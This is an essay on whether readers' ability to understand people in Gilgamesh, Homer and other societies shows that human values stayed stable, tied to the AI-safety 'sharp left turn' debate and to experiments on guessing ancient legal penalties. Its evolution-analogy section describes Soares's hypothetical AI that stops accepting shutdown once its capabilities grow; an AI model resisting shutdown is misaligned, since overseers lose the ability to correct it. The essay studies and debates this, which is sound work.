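# Does Understanding People of Other Eras Show That Human Values Stayed Stable?

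## The argument and where it comes from

People today can usually understand why characters in very old stories act as they do, even when those characters live very differently from them. In the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, which was being written down in Mesopotamia nearly four thousand years ago, a king watches his closest friend die and then travels to the edge of the world to find a way to escape death. In Homer's *Iliad*, the warrior Achilles stops fighting because his commander has taken a captive woman from him, and he returns to the war after the enemy kills his dearest companion. Few modern readers would defend owning a captive, but they can still see why Achilles is furious.

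Some people take this as evidence about human values in general, and even about artificial intelligence. Since the time of those scribes, humans have learned to cure infections, split atoms and land on the Moon. If they kept wanting much the same things throughout, then at least one kind of mind has gained enormous power without its values going astray, which would be a weak reason to hope that an AI could do the same.

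The argument depends on intelligibility, the degree to which an observer can understand why someone acted. This is separate from endorsement, which is approving of a motive or its result. Most readers of the *Iliad* can understand why its characters act but are far from endorsing their motives or the results. A value is something a person wants or cares about. Core values are the basic things people want for their own sake, such as company or respect, as opposed to learned ways of getting them. A drive is a built-in push towards some kind of thing, like hunger or curiosity, though writers in this debate often use "drive" and "value" interchangeably.

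Capability growth is an increase in what an agent or a society can bring about, whatever its goals. Value drift is a change over time in what people value, how much weight they give each thing when two conflict, or whose interests they think matter. A change in beliefs or circumstances alone is not value drift. For example, a farmer who stops sacrificing to the rain god because he no longer believes in him still wants rain as much as before.

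Researchers who measure drift in AI systems need something more exact. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), a study of personas that language models play in simulated conversations, counts a persona as having drifted if its position on a five-point scale across all its conversations differs from its position in the first two. The historical argument has no such baseline or scale, because nobody surveyed the ancient Greeks about their values, so it has to rely on whether we can understand them instead.

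### The evolution analogy

The observation about old stories entered AI safety through a dispute over what evolution did to humans. Developers train a modern AI by gradient descent, which adjusts the system's internal numbers a little at a time to improve its score on some measure. They can check which behaviour scores well, but they do not directly choose what the system will want. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that a similar process produced humans, and that the result should worry anyone who trains an AI.

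The score in the human case was inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky pointed out that selection for this one outcome did not produce creatures who want it. People want food, sex and children, among many other things, and in the ancestral environment those wants happened to spread genes. Then a burst of technology, including contraception, let people have sex without having offspring. The puzzle is older than the worry about AI. In *Against Nature*, Pinker asked why people whom natural selection shaped to multiply would use contraception, adopt children or choose celibacy.

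Yudkowsky also gave a reason to expect the same thing from AI. A mind with false beliefs makes false predictions, and these failures push it towards better beliefs whatever its goals are. Nothing similar corrects a goal that matches the training target in every situation tried so far but differs from it elsewhere. He concluded that an AI's capabilities generalise further than its alignment, the match between what it pursues and what its makers intended.

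In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares named the predicted event the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's capabilities carry over to situations far outside its training but its good behaviour does not. He imagines a company that trains an AI in many video games to pursue goals stated in English and to let certain characters remove it from play. The training works, and the company decides that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes much more capable. Its reasoning skill carries over to new situations, but its willingness to accept shutdown collapses, because being switched off interferes with almost any goal. Soares draws a parallel with apes, who ate because they were hungry and could not reason about fitness. Their human descendants can, but they invented condoms and would resist anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food.

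### Sotala's reply

Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, objected to both halves of this story. He argued that evolution selected humans for particular traits, never for fitness as such, and that fitness measures how strongly it selected for them.

He works through an example with a hundred moths and a breeder who likes light ones. At the start, 120 copies of a colour gene are the light version and 80 are the dark version. The breeder lets all 36 moths with two light copies reproduce, along with 36 of the 48 mixed ones and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. If each breeding moth passes on a hundred copies, the next generation has 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark, and the light share rises from 60% to 67.5%. Each version's fitness is its number of copies after breeding divided by its number before, which is 45 for light and 32.5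 for dark. Comparing the two figures shows how much the breeding favoured light moths, but it would be odd to describe the breeder as aiming at fitness, because the breeder just wanted light moths.

In the wild, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Birds in England ate the dark peppered moths until factory soot blackened the cities, then ate the light ones, and the light moths regained the advantage when the air cleared. Sotala argued that if evolution has no single lasting target, there is no reason to expect it to produce minds that pursue one, rather than minds that pursue the things it did select for, such as the survival of their children. People do pursue those things. Someone training an AI to classify pictures keeps the criterion fixed, so on this reading the analogy implies that the AI will keep doing what its training rewarded.

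A commenter on the post made a good point against part of this. Dark moths spread in sooty cities because they survived better there, so survival and reproduction look like the steady target and colour like the means. The commenter added that AI training can work the same way. When a Go-playing program learns against copies of itself, a tactic that won early on stops winning once the copies learn to counter it. Sotala answered that winning at Go means the same thing throughout training, whereas evolution may favour a trait in one period and select against it in the next. The exchange did not settle what evolution's target "really" was, and perhaps nothing could. Sotala's second objection does not depend on the answer, because it concerns what people want now compared with what they wanted before.

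That objection concerns the standard story about contraception, in which sexual desire used to produce children until contraception cut the link. Sotala replied that sexual desire was never enough. Infants need years of care, so they survive only where adults also want to keep them alive, and adults have always been able to decide otherwise. His evidence comes from *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey of how different societies treat the young. The Aché, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family and left any others in the jungle. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, where women often had several brief affairs before settling into something like marriage, 54 of the 141 births in one field study ended in infanticide.

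Family size also depends on how much of a burden children are. Foragers have to carry and feed children who contribute little until well into their teens, so they have fewer than farmers, who can put children to work early. Sotala infers that evolution gave people many separate desires, including desires for sex, for having children and for looking after children, and a way of weighing them that responds to conditions. He takes up the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that growing wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers. If so, small modern families result from the same way of weighing desires under new conditions. He also cites a 2022 study in which 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any, and reads the other 78% as people who have or want them, though some may have been undecided.

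The ethnography shows that limiting one's family is not new, but it is weaker evidence that today's small families come from the same trade-off. A forager mother who cannot carry two infants may raise more surviving children by giving up one, while a well-fed couple who stop at one child have no such reason. Another commenter objected that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception because the mother has already gone through the strain and danger of pregnancy, and said this is why contraception changes birth rates so much wherever it arrives. Sotala replied that he had not meant to treat the two as equivalent. He also granted that populations now falling below replacement might count as a large shift, but he gave this less weight than the fact that most individuals still want children.

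### Two versions of the analogy

When the first commenter challenged him, Sotala separated two claims that he thought people were conflating. The weak claim is that once a process has created a goal, its purpose in creating that goal stops mattering. The creature pursues the goal even where doing so no longer serves the original purpose, so people who train an AI to do something in one setting have no particular reason to expect the same in a very different one. The strong claim is that the human record gives positive reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart so far from its training that it becomes practically unrecognisable. Sotala accepts the weak claim but rejects the strong one, though he allows that perhaps nobody holds it in quite those words.

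The commenter replied that the weak version was the whole argument and was enough for a sharp left turn. Their disagreement depends mainly on whether the weak version is enough. If it is, showing that people kept their old desires offers little reassurance, because that was never in dispute.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares made a modest claim and a bolder one. The modest claim is that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value. Parents love their children, he noted, and would mostly go on loving them if the children somehow gave up their genomes. The bolder claim is that a future run by an AI that cared about goodness only in the way people care about fitness would not be particularly good. This claim is about outcomes, and it could be true of an AI whose motives everyone understood. It is therefore different from the strong version Sotala was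 attacking, and evidence of recognisable values does not bear on it directly.

### Gilgamesh and the tribal warrior

The commenter also argued that abstract drives, such as curiosity, can produce wholly new behaviour when the world changes. Sotala agreed, but asked whether very different behaviour amounts to a sharp left turn in values. He answered with the intelligibility argument, writing that if humans had been through such a turn, the values of our early ancestors "should look unrecognizable to us", and ours to them. Yet people read Gilgamesh, Homer and Shakespeare and more or less understand what motivates the characters, he argued, and an anthropologist can live with a remote tribe and gain at least a basic understanding of how its members think.

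He also made the comparison in the other direction. If people of the distant past heard about a group who found a powerful magic and worked hard to rid the world of disease with it, they would miss the technical details and might wonder why anyone would share the cure beyond the tribe. But they would understand the motive, since people have always hated disease. Those whose ancestors settled the Pacific islands by sea could make sense of a voyage to the Moon. These are guesses about people nobody can ask, so this half of the comparison has much less support than the half about reading Homer.

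Sotala himself raised a possible counterexample. A tribal warrior who prizes valour in combat, and who kills and enslaves neighbours, might find universal human rights and office work alien and repulsive. Modern people can still see the appeal of prowess and power, and they enjoy tamer forms of both in sport and fiction. But the warrior's disgust at modern life still looks like a difference in values.

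To deal with it, Sotala proposed a model with two levels. The lower level consists of deep values, which stay relatively constant. The upper level consists of emotional responses, tastes and identities, which a person learns as strategies for satisfying the deep values. A person can in principle revise these strategies, though inborn temperament may limit how far. The warrior wanted love, respect and power. Fighting was how a man got them in his society, and over the years he came to find fighting beautiful and its absence shameful. If he could see that the modern world offers other ways to get these things, and could bear to unlearn what he had invested so much in, he "might come to see our society as not that horrible".

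The model may explain the warrior too easily. Anyone defending the stability of deep values can assign each apparent change to the upper level, and Sotala does not offer an independent way to tell which level a change belongs to. The warrior is also hypothetical, and whether he would in fact change his mind is an open question.

How well old stories test whether values stayed stable depends on when the human left turn is supposed to have happened, and its two proponents date it differently. Yudkowsky places it long after the beginning of farming, when modern technology arrived. If so, Homer's audience lived before it and today's readers live after it, so comparing them is relevant. Soares draws his parallel with the transition from apes to humans. On that dating, Gilgamesh and the members of remote tribes come far too late to serve as the "before" case, because they are already fully human.

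### From people to AI

Sotala called the evolutionary record at most weak evidence about AI, warned against reasoning by analogy, and thought there were more direct arguments that seemed worrying. Still, he expected that if an AI carried its drives into new situations the way people have, humans would generally be happy with the result.

Writers on both sides have doubted that the human case transfers to AI at all. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), argued that the sudden human jump in capability had causes peculiar to evolution. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* recommends comparing AI training with the work of a breeder who has a particular result in mind, much like Sotala's breeder of moths. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise differences that support the opposite conclusion. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online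 supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they trace human kindness to accidents of primate history and culture that an AI will not share. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from the same supplement, they add that natural selection had to pass everything on through a genome of about 750 megabytes, which favoured simple solutions such as real friendliness over elaborate pretence. Gradient descent adjusts billions of numbers directly and is under much less pressure to find simple solutions. If they are right, the stability of human values is little reason for comfort about AI, but human contraception is also weaker evidence for their warning than they first thought.

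Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objected that the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would condemn any descendants who change through selection or training, including human ones. Modern people are such descendants of Homer's audience, so the old stories bear on the dispute.

Laid out in full, the intelligibility argument needs six premises:

1. People today really do understand why people in distant times and places acted as they did. Feeling that one understands is not enough, since a reader can feel certain and be wrong.
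2. Such understanding would be unlikely unless both sides shared most of their core values.
3. The differences that remain, like the warrior's contempt for office life, are differences in learned strategies or in circumstances and leave core values untouched.
4. Human capability grew enormously over the same period, so that core values had a real chance to come apart under the strain and did not.
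5. AI systems resemble humans closely enough, in how they acquire values and how they gain power, for the human record to say something about them.
6. An AI whose values stayed recognisable to people would also bring about results that people could be glad of.

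## How people understand the motives of distant others

Philosophers and anthropologists have described three ways readers can come to understand Achilles, and what their understanding shows about shared values depends on which way they use. Readers can imagine themselves in Achilles' position and notice what they would want. They can assume that he makes sense and look for an interpretation of his words that fits that assumption. Or they can learn how life among Homeric warriors worked, much as people learn a language. Most readers probably do some of each without noticing.

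### Imagining oneself in another's place

Philosophers call this kind of imagining simulation, because readers use their own minds to model someone else's. They imagine the other person's situation, bring their own wants and reactions to it, and attribute the resulting feeling or decision to that person.

In the Iliad, Achilles' commander, Agamemnon, has to give up his own captive, so he takes Briseis, whom the army had awarded to Achilles. A modern reader might imagine a manager publicly taking away a reward the reader had earned. The reader feels angry, no longer wants to work for such a person, and supposes that Achilles felt the same. If that is right, the reader and Achilles share at least this reaction.

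The same exercise works less well later in the poem. The war goes badly without Achilles, and Agamemnon offers him gold, horses, seven towns, one of his own daughters in marriage and the return of Briseis. A reader who has been imagining a wronged employee would probably expect him to accept such a large settlement, but Achilles refuses. Ajax, one of the men who bring the offer, is also baffled, because men accept payment even from the killer of a brother or a son, while Achilles refuses it over one girl. Ajax belongs to the same army and century as Achilles, so failing to simulate someone is weak evidence that two eras had different values.

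The classic reason for expecting simulation to work comes from David Hume. His *Of Liberty and Necessity* lists ambition, avarice, self-love, vanity, friendship, generosity and public spirit as the sources of human action in every age, and advises anyone who wants to know the Greeks and Romans to study the French and English. Hume thought these shared motives made behaviour predictable. A man who leaves a purse full of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross, he wrote, can no more expect to find it there an hour later than he can expect it to fly away. Hume also thought that people behave differently because custom and education mould them from infancy and the passions mix "in various degrees". On this view, people share a repertoire, the list of things they value at all, but differ in the weights they give to its items.

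Hume's way of handling contrary evidence is less convincing. If a traveller described a people without avarice, ambition or revenge, Hume wrote, we should call him a liar, just as if he had reported centaurs and dragons. He doubted the Roman historian Quintus Curtius on the same grounds, for describing Alexander the Great rushing alone at crowds of enemies. This rule is sensible for catching forgeries, but someone who rejects every report of unfamiliar motives cannot then cite the remaining reports as proof that motives are always familiar.

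Giambattista Vico, writing in Naples a little before Hume, gave a different reason for thinking that we can understand the past. In his *New Science* he argued that people can understand laws, customs and nations because people made them, whereas only God, who made nature, fully understands it. He believed that every nation had some form of religion, marriage and burial. Yet he thought that early people reasoned in images and had such powerful imaginations that a modern person could scarcely follow their thinking. He reported that it had taken him about twenty years of work to do so.

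The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, who admired Vico, argued that cultures can communicate across time and space only because they share something human. He also thought that ultimate values conflict and that whole cultures rank them differently, so what they share need not be large. In notes published by the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library, he wrote that the permanent features of human beings differ only in degree from more transient ones. This fits poorly with Sotala's model, in which deep values stay constant while strategies can be revised. If Berlin was right, some features change more slowly than others, and there may be no clear line between the core and the rest.

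The philosopher R. G. Collingwood gave the most detailed account of what historians do when they simulate, and it offers the least support for the idea of constant values. In *The Idea of History*, he held that historians understand past actions by rethinking the agent's thoughts for themselves. His example is an edict in the Theodosian Code, a collection of Roman imperial laws. To understand the edict rather than just translate it, the historian has to picture the situation as the emperor saw it, work out what else the emperor could have done, and go through the reasons for choosing this course.

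This method recovers reasoning, and Collingwood deliberately left out most other things. He excluded eating, sleeping and making love from history, but not the customs that people build around them. He also didn't think anyone could relive a past feeling, such as Archimedes' triumph at his discovery. So a historian could follow every step of the emperor's deliberation and still learn little about whether they both care about the same things for their own sake.

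Collingwood also rejected Hume's uniform human nature. He wrote that the habits of a feudal baron were fairly constant as long as there was a feudal society for barons to live in, and that eighteenth-century philosophers had mistaken the habits of their own time and place for the faculties of mankind. When a historian manages to think a past thought, this shows that the historian's mind can think in that way, or that it "has become able" to through the effort of studying. An ability acquired through study is poor evidence that the two minds were alike beforehand. Failure to understand a period is not very informative either, since Collingwood thought that historians who find nothing intelligible in a period and call it a dark age reveal more about themselves than about the period.

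People can also simulate motives they do not have, which makes it harder to infer shared values from successful simulation. A reader who is told to suppose that honour matters more than life can work out what Achilles will do without valuing honour that way. The inference is therefore strongest when the reader needs few such instructions and reacts as the character does.

### Why the model might fit everyone

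Some writers have argued from biology that one human mind should always be a usable model of another. In *On Universality and Uniqueness*, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides asked how human nature could be universal when every person is genetically unique, and answered that evolution produces both the universal features and the individual differences. Their argument concerns complex adaptations, traits like the eye that need many genes working together. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, explains the reasoning with a simple calculation.

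If gene B is useful only to creatures that also have gene A, selection barely favours B until A is common. The same then applies to a gene C that depends on both. If an adaptation needs six genes, and a tenth of the population carries each one independently of the rest, the chance that an individual has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Even that individual would pass on only about half of the set to each child. Yudkowsky concludes that in a species that reproduces sexually, complex adaptations must be practically universal, apart from some differences between the sexes. People can differ in single genes, much as one bird has slightly smoother feathers than another, but all the birds have wings. He applies this conclusion to the brain and therefore to the machinery of emotion.

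Commenters on the post thought the rule was too strict. One pointed out that if a fifth of the population has gene A, gene B still gets a fifth of its full advantage, which may be enough for it to spread. The same commenter noted that selection can preserve variety indefinitely when a gene is useful only while it is rare, as with some genes for disease resistance. Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010), written years before he made the argument from Gilgamesh, is also a partial challenge. It draws on Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, who accept that humans have had too little time to evolve new complex adaptations since leaving their ancestral environment but dispute that the machinery has otherwise stayed much the same.

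These objections weaken the argument only slightly. A more serious limit is that it covers only the inherited machinery. Every human may inherit the machinery for pity, yet some people may feel far more pity than others, and the six-gene calculation does not show whether people pity strangers or only their own kin. Yudkowsky also told one commenter that the rule does not hold for artefacts or memes (the ideas and customs that people copy from each other), because people can change many parts of them at once.

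If the biological argument is sound, readers can follow Gilgamesh because genomes change slowly, and four thousand years was too short for evolution to rebuild human emotions, whatever people invented in that time. The growth of human power would then have put less strain on the emotional part of human values than is assumed in the historical argument. Another commenter contrasted this with minds that people design, where a builder can make coordinated changes that evolution cannot.

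### Assuming that others make sense

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying a language nobody has translated. The linguist watches what people say in which circumstances and guesses at what they mean. Quine thought that if a guess implies the speakers believe something plainly absurd, the translation is more likely to be wrong than the speakers. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, which says that an interpreter must assume others are mostly rational and mostly right in order to understand them.

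Donald Davidson made the principle of charity central to his account of understanding. He argued that whether a person accepts a sentence as true depends on both what the sentence means and what the person believes, and that an interpreter starts out knowing neither. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gives the example of a ketch and a yawl, two kinds of sailing boat that differ in where the smaller mast stands. A ketch sails past, and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the boat, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, it is more likely that he uses the word "yawl" differently from you. You therefore reinterpret the word so that his belief is sensible. With a wholly unknown language, the interpreter has to do this for all the words at once, by assuming that the speakers are right about most things and working out the meanings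 from there, which is why Davidson wrote that charity "is forced on us."

An interpreter starts with a record of what people said and did, assumes that they broadly agreed with us, and works out a translation together with a set of beliefs and desires. For example, Achilles complains that Agamemnon has robbed him of *timē*, a Greek word that covers both worth and honour. If he meant the worth of his possessions, it would be absurd to refuse Agamemnon's treasure, which is worth far more than what he lost. If he meant his standing among the other warriors, the refusal makes sense, because treasure from the man who humiliated him may not restore it. A charitable interpreter chooses standing. There is good evidence for that reading elsewhere in the poem, but an interpreter who chose it because it makes Achilles reasonable cannot then use his reasonableness as evidence that he agreed with us.

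Davidson used the principle of charity to attack the idea that another people might have a completely alien conceptual scheme, a system of categories so different from ours that their beliefs and desires had no counterparts among our own. He argues that two languages express the same scheme if people can translate one into the other, so a wholly alien scheme would need a language that nobody could translate into ours. He then asks what would make it a language at all.

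One suggestion is that an alien language organises the world or experience. But only something with parts can be organised. A person can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but would be bewildered if told to organise the closet itself and leave them alone. A language that picks out items such as losing a button or stubbing a toe is already much like ours. The other suggestion is that the alien language fits the evidence. Davidson replies that a theory which fits all the possible evidence is a true theory, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". To rule this out, he uses the logician Alfred Tarski's test for a theory of truth, which requires the theory to yield, for every sentence, a statement such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". When the sentence on the left is foreign, the right-hand side must translate it. Davidson concludes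 that we cannot separate our idea of truth in a language from translating it, and so have no clear idea of a language that is mostly true and wholly untranslatable.

He allowed that translation can partly fail, and that we can recognise the failures because most of the rest translates well. But when others seem to think differently from us, he argued, nothing forces us to decide whether they have different concepts or different opinions.

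Davidson warned against reading his argument as proof that all people share the same outlook. If we cannot make sense of the claim that conceptual schemes are different, he wrote, we cannot make sense of the claim that they are one either. His argument also leaves much room for disagreement about values. In *Mental Events* (1970) he extended charity beyond belief, holding that an interpreter has to see the other person as someone who loves the good, by the interpreter's own standards. But most of the agreement that interpretation needs can be on dull matters, such as that fire burns and wounds hurt. Achilles and a modern reader may agree on thousands of these and still disagree about whether a man may own Briseis.

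Richard Grandy thought that maximising a speaker's true beliefs, as under the principle of charity, was the wrong aim for an interpreter. In 1973 he proposed the principle of humanity, under which the interpreter attributes the beliefs and desires that a person like us would have in the speaker's position, including the mistakes. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only guest who really has a martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, where Paul cannot see him. An interpreter who simply maximised true beliefs would take Paul to be talking about the man in the garden. Grandy's interpreter would take him to have made an ordinary mistake about the man in front of him.

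Grandy's principle is closer to how people read old books. When a Homeric warrior sacrifices an ox for a fair wind, the reader does not need to interpret his belief about the gods as true, only to see how someone with his upbringing could hold it. But a reader who follows the principle starts by assuming a shared human psychology, in which Achilles connects wants, beliefs and circumstances roughly as the reader does. The reader therefore cannot use the resulting understanding as fresh evidence for that assumption.

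### Learning a way of life

Anthropologists often understand people by living with them until their behaviour becomes familiar. Evans-Pritchard's *Witchcraft* (1935) draws on twenty months among the Azande of central Africa. His later book on them describes how they deal with misfortune. If a granary collapses on people sitting in its shade, the Azande know that termites ate the supports, but they invoke witchcraft to explain why it fell when those particular people were underneath. To find out who was responsible, they may give poison to a chicken, ask a question and see whether the bird lives. Evans-Pritchard thought that such witches did not exist, but he learned to use the idea of witchcraft as readily as his hosts did. He remarked that consulting this oracle was as satisfactory a way of running his household as any he knew.

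This kind of understanding is a skill, learned through long exposure and correction by people who already know the practice. The philosopher Peter Winch thought that Evans-Pritchard had still measured the Azande against the wrong standard. *Different cultures, different rationalities?* (Lukes, 2000) reviews Winch's 1964 essay and the later disputes over it. The Azande held that witchcraft is a substance passed from father to son, so one proven witch would seem to make every man in his clan a witch. They did not draw this conclusion, and Evans-Pritchard thought they had left a contradiction unresolved. Winch replied that the mistake was the European's, for pressing the idea that far. He argued that Zande magic might express a recognition that life is subject to chance, and give people a way to deal with resentment and go on living together. He rejected the view that it was a failed attempt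 at science. In his view, outsiders who want to understand it have to extend their own idea of what makes sense.

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz argued that an anthropologist can understand other people without sharing their feelings. His essay *From the Native's Point of View* (1974) discusses the private diary of Bronisław Malinowski, a founder of modern fieldwork, which showed that he had often disliked the islanders he described so well. Geertz compared understanding other people to getting a joke or catching an allusion. It requires learning the words, images and institutions through which people present themselves to one another.

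A student of Greek comes to understand why Achilles rejects Agamemnon's gifts by learning the conventions of his world. A warrior's prizes showed his rank, so Agamemnon publicly lowered Achilles when he took Briseis from him. Lavish gifts and a marriage into Agamemnon's family could also put Achilles in his debt, and Agamemnon adds, when he makes the offer, that Achilles should submit to him as the greater king. The student can understand the refusal without caring about prizes, and may think the whole system was dreadful.

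If understanding works this way, it may show little more than that people are good at learning each other's customs, just as an English speaker's learning Japanese does not show that the two languages are alike. But both Winch and Geertz relied on some common ground. According to Lukes, Winch ended his essay by citing Vico and naming birth, death and sexual relations as "limiting notions" that any conception of human life involves. Geertz explained *lek*, a Balinese word that translators usually render as "shame", by comparing it to stage fright, the fear of failing in a public performance. The comparison works because his readers have felt stage fright or can easily imagine it. This common ground is limited, however. Every society has to do something about its dead, but that settles very little about how much a death should matter or whose death counts.

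Scholars have long argued over whether to explain Captain Cook's death by assuming a good sense common to all people or by learning Hawaiian culture from within. As Lukes tells it, Cook reached Hawaii late in 1778, during a festival for the yearly return of the god Lono. His ships sailed clockwise around the island, like the procession carrying the god's image, and the Hawaiians wrapped him in cloth, held out his arms and fed him pig as part of the festival's rites. After he left, a mast broke, and he came back outside the festival season. When the islanders stole a boat, he went ashore to take their king hostage, and a crowd killed him.

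Marshall Sahlins argued that the Hawaiians had received Cook as a form of Lono, and that his return at the wrong time turned him into a rival to the king. Gananath Obeyesekere answered that this was a European myth. He argued that Hawaiians had the same practical sense as anyone else and could see that Cook spoke no Hawaiian and came from Britain. In his account, they had installed Cook as a chief, and they killed him because supplying his ships had used up their food. Sahlins replied that speaking a foreign language and coming from over the sea would not have counted against Cook, because the Hawaiians believed that Lono himself was foreign and came from beyond the horizon.

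Lukes sides with Sahlins on method, because an interpreter who keeps asking what would be natural to suppose will make everything strange seem familiar. Lukes had recommended charity to anthropologists in 1982, and he credits Obeyesekere, Sahlins's opponent, with convincing him that this was a mistake. But he rejects the idea that different cultures have different rationalities. Nothing in Sahlins's account suggests that the Hawaiians could not draw inferences or recognise a man when they saw one, and Lukes thinks people everywhere try to understand, predict and control the world around them. People who share this way of thinking may still want control for different purposes.

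Sahlins and Obeyesekere disagreed on most points, yet both gave Captain Cook's killers motives that any reader can follow: defending a king against a rival, or getting rid of guests who had eaten the stores. These motives fit Hume's list of passions reasonably well. But the two explanations conflict and are about equally easy to understand, so the feeling that one has understood an action does not show which explanation is correct.

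### Charity and forecasts

The principle of charity raises the most direct objection to the historical argument. If interpreters must find other people largely sensible to understand them at all, they will find Homer's characters sensible whether or not values have changed since. Davidson thought that interpreters really do share this agreement with anyone who has a language, rather than inventing it. But a people whose values had drifted a long way would also have a language and be intelligible, so understanding them would not show that values had stayed stable.

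The usual reply is that charity secures some understanding of the whole but not correct forecasts of particular judgments. Someone interpreting Achilles after finishing the poem can adjust the meaning of *timē*, or the desires they attribute to him, until his refusal fits. A reader who stops at the end of Agamemnon's offer and writes down what Achilles will say can't make that adjustment. Several interpretations may fit everything up to that line but imply different replies. Blind prediction here means forecasting or judging what people did or valued before being told, and charity alone could not produce a good record at it. Experiments on understanding can use the same idea.

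The reply seems right, but only some forecasts are useful. Hume was certain that his friend would not hold a hand in the fire until it burned away. Anyone could predict the same of almost anyone, including people with very different ideals. A forecast is useful when it concerns a question that people with different values would answer differently.

People can also learn to forecast others' behaviour correctly without sharing their values. Hume describes a prisoner who foresees his own execution from the constancy of his guards as surely as from the working of the axe. The prisoner knows what the guards will do but does not want it. After twenty months among the Azande, Evans-Pritchard could presumably have predicted whom a sick man would suspect of witchcraft, without believing in witches or sharing the suspicion. A classicist who correctly predicts Achilles' refusal may likewise have learned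 what to expect without sharing his values. Correct forecasts would support the case for shared values most if they came from people who knew the facts of a situation but had had little chance to study the society it comes from.

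## Tests of understanding between past and present

Researchers can use ancient laws to test whether people can predict the judgments of a society they have never studied, because a law records both an offence and a penalty that shows how seriously the lawmakers took it. They can describe the offence to people, ask them to guess the penalty, and compare their guesses with the real one.

### Guessing ancient punishments

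In *Hammurabi in the genome*, Sznycer and Patrick describe an experiment they published in 2020. They took offences from the Laws of Eshnunna, a Mesopotamian code about 3,800 years old, and the Tang Code, a Chinese code about 1,400 years old, and added modern offences from Pennsylvania for comparison. According to the University of Central Florida's *New study offers clues to origin of laws*, the raters lived in the United States and India, and each saw offences from one of the codes without the punishments. Some imagined they were lawmakers and set a fine for each offence, while others set prison terms. The researchers excluded anyone who had attended law school because they wanted untrained reactions.

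The lawmakers of Eshnunna set fines of 60 shekels of silver for a man who bit out another man's eye, 15 for an owner who failed to restrain an aggressive ox that killed a slave, and 10 for someone who seized a boat fraudulently.

The more serious the raters thought an offence was, the heavier its real punishment tended to be. The two researchers described the match as imperfect but substantial in *Intuitions about justice are a consistent part of human nature across cultures*, published in The Conversation. *Origins of the Human Sense of Justice* (Sznycer, 2021) reported that people in 22 countries could reliably guess the core of the same ancient laws. Sznycer and Patrick think that human brains supply some universal principles of justice, along with settings that each culture adjusts.

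This is blind prediction, so the principle of charity cannot explain it. But some comparisons were easy. Modern raters agreed with the Tang lawmakers that beating someone to death in a fight is worse than gambling for goods, and it is hard to imagine a lasting society disagreeing. Jones, Robinson and Kurzban (2007), in *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice*, had already argued that people in different cultures agree closely about violence, theft and fraud, the core of criminal law.

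Modern raters disagreed sharply with Tang law about one offence, a master's killing of a slave who had done nothing wrong. The raters thought it was very serious, but the legal penalty was a year of penal servitude, or a payment of 20 chin of copper instead. The penalty for killing someone in a brawl was strangulation or a payment of 120 chin. Sznycer and Patrick explain the disagreement as one of the settings that cultures adjust. They may be right, but this setting determines whose death matters, which is a large part of what people mean by a society's values.

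A correlation between ratings and punishments can stay high despite such a disagreement. Suppose raters and lawmakers rank 20 offences in the same order, except that lawmakers rank one offence fifth least serious and raters rank it the worst of all. That offence moves 15 places between the two rankings, and the 15 offences it overtakes each move one place. The standard formula for rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in places for each offence and n is the number of offences. Here Σd² is 225 + 15 = 240, so the correlation is 1 − 1,440/7,980, or about 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

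The researchers also had few codes to choose from. They ruled out codes whose tablets were badly damaged and codes whose punishments have no common scale, such as exile and burning. The Laws of Eshnunna qualified because they punish enough offences with fines. But a comparison of fines leaves out the offences they punish with death, including a wife's adultery. Modern raters would probably disagree with the lawmakers of Eshnunna much more about adultery than about a bitten eye.

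Wee, Sznycer and Krems (2025), in *Laws about bodily damage originate from shared intuitions*, ran a more precise test using compensation for injuries. They recruited 614 people in the United States and India and kept 509 after excluding those who failed attention checks or had studied law or medicine. The participants rated more than thirty losses, such as a foot, a canine tooth or the hearing in one ear. Some rated how hard life would be afterwards, others how angry they or the victim would feel, and others how much compensation the law should award. The researchers compared these ratings with three modern compensation laws and two medieval codes, from Kent (about 600) and the Baltic island of Gotland (about 1220).

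The American ratings had an average correlation of 0.82 with the Kentish payments, and the Indian ratings 0.77. The figures for Gotland were 0.86 and 0.77, though the researchers had not registered that analysis in advance. The pattern also held when they removed items such as "both hands", so it did not arise only because participants rated two of a body part above one.

These correlations are strong, but an eye is more useful than a toe in any period, and Wee and colleagues allow that people may simply learn from experience what each body part is good for. If so, the agreement mostly shows that people everywhere want a working body. The Kentish lawmakers also cared about rank. Anyone who killed a *læt*, a dependant who ranked below an ordinary free man, owed 80, 60 or 40 shillings depending on the victim's class. The participants did not have to guess any such payments. The researchers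 also could not easily go further back in time, because older codes often list few body parts or demand an eye for an eye instead of setting a payment.

### Reading emotions in ancient sculpture

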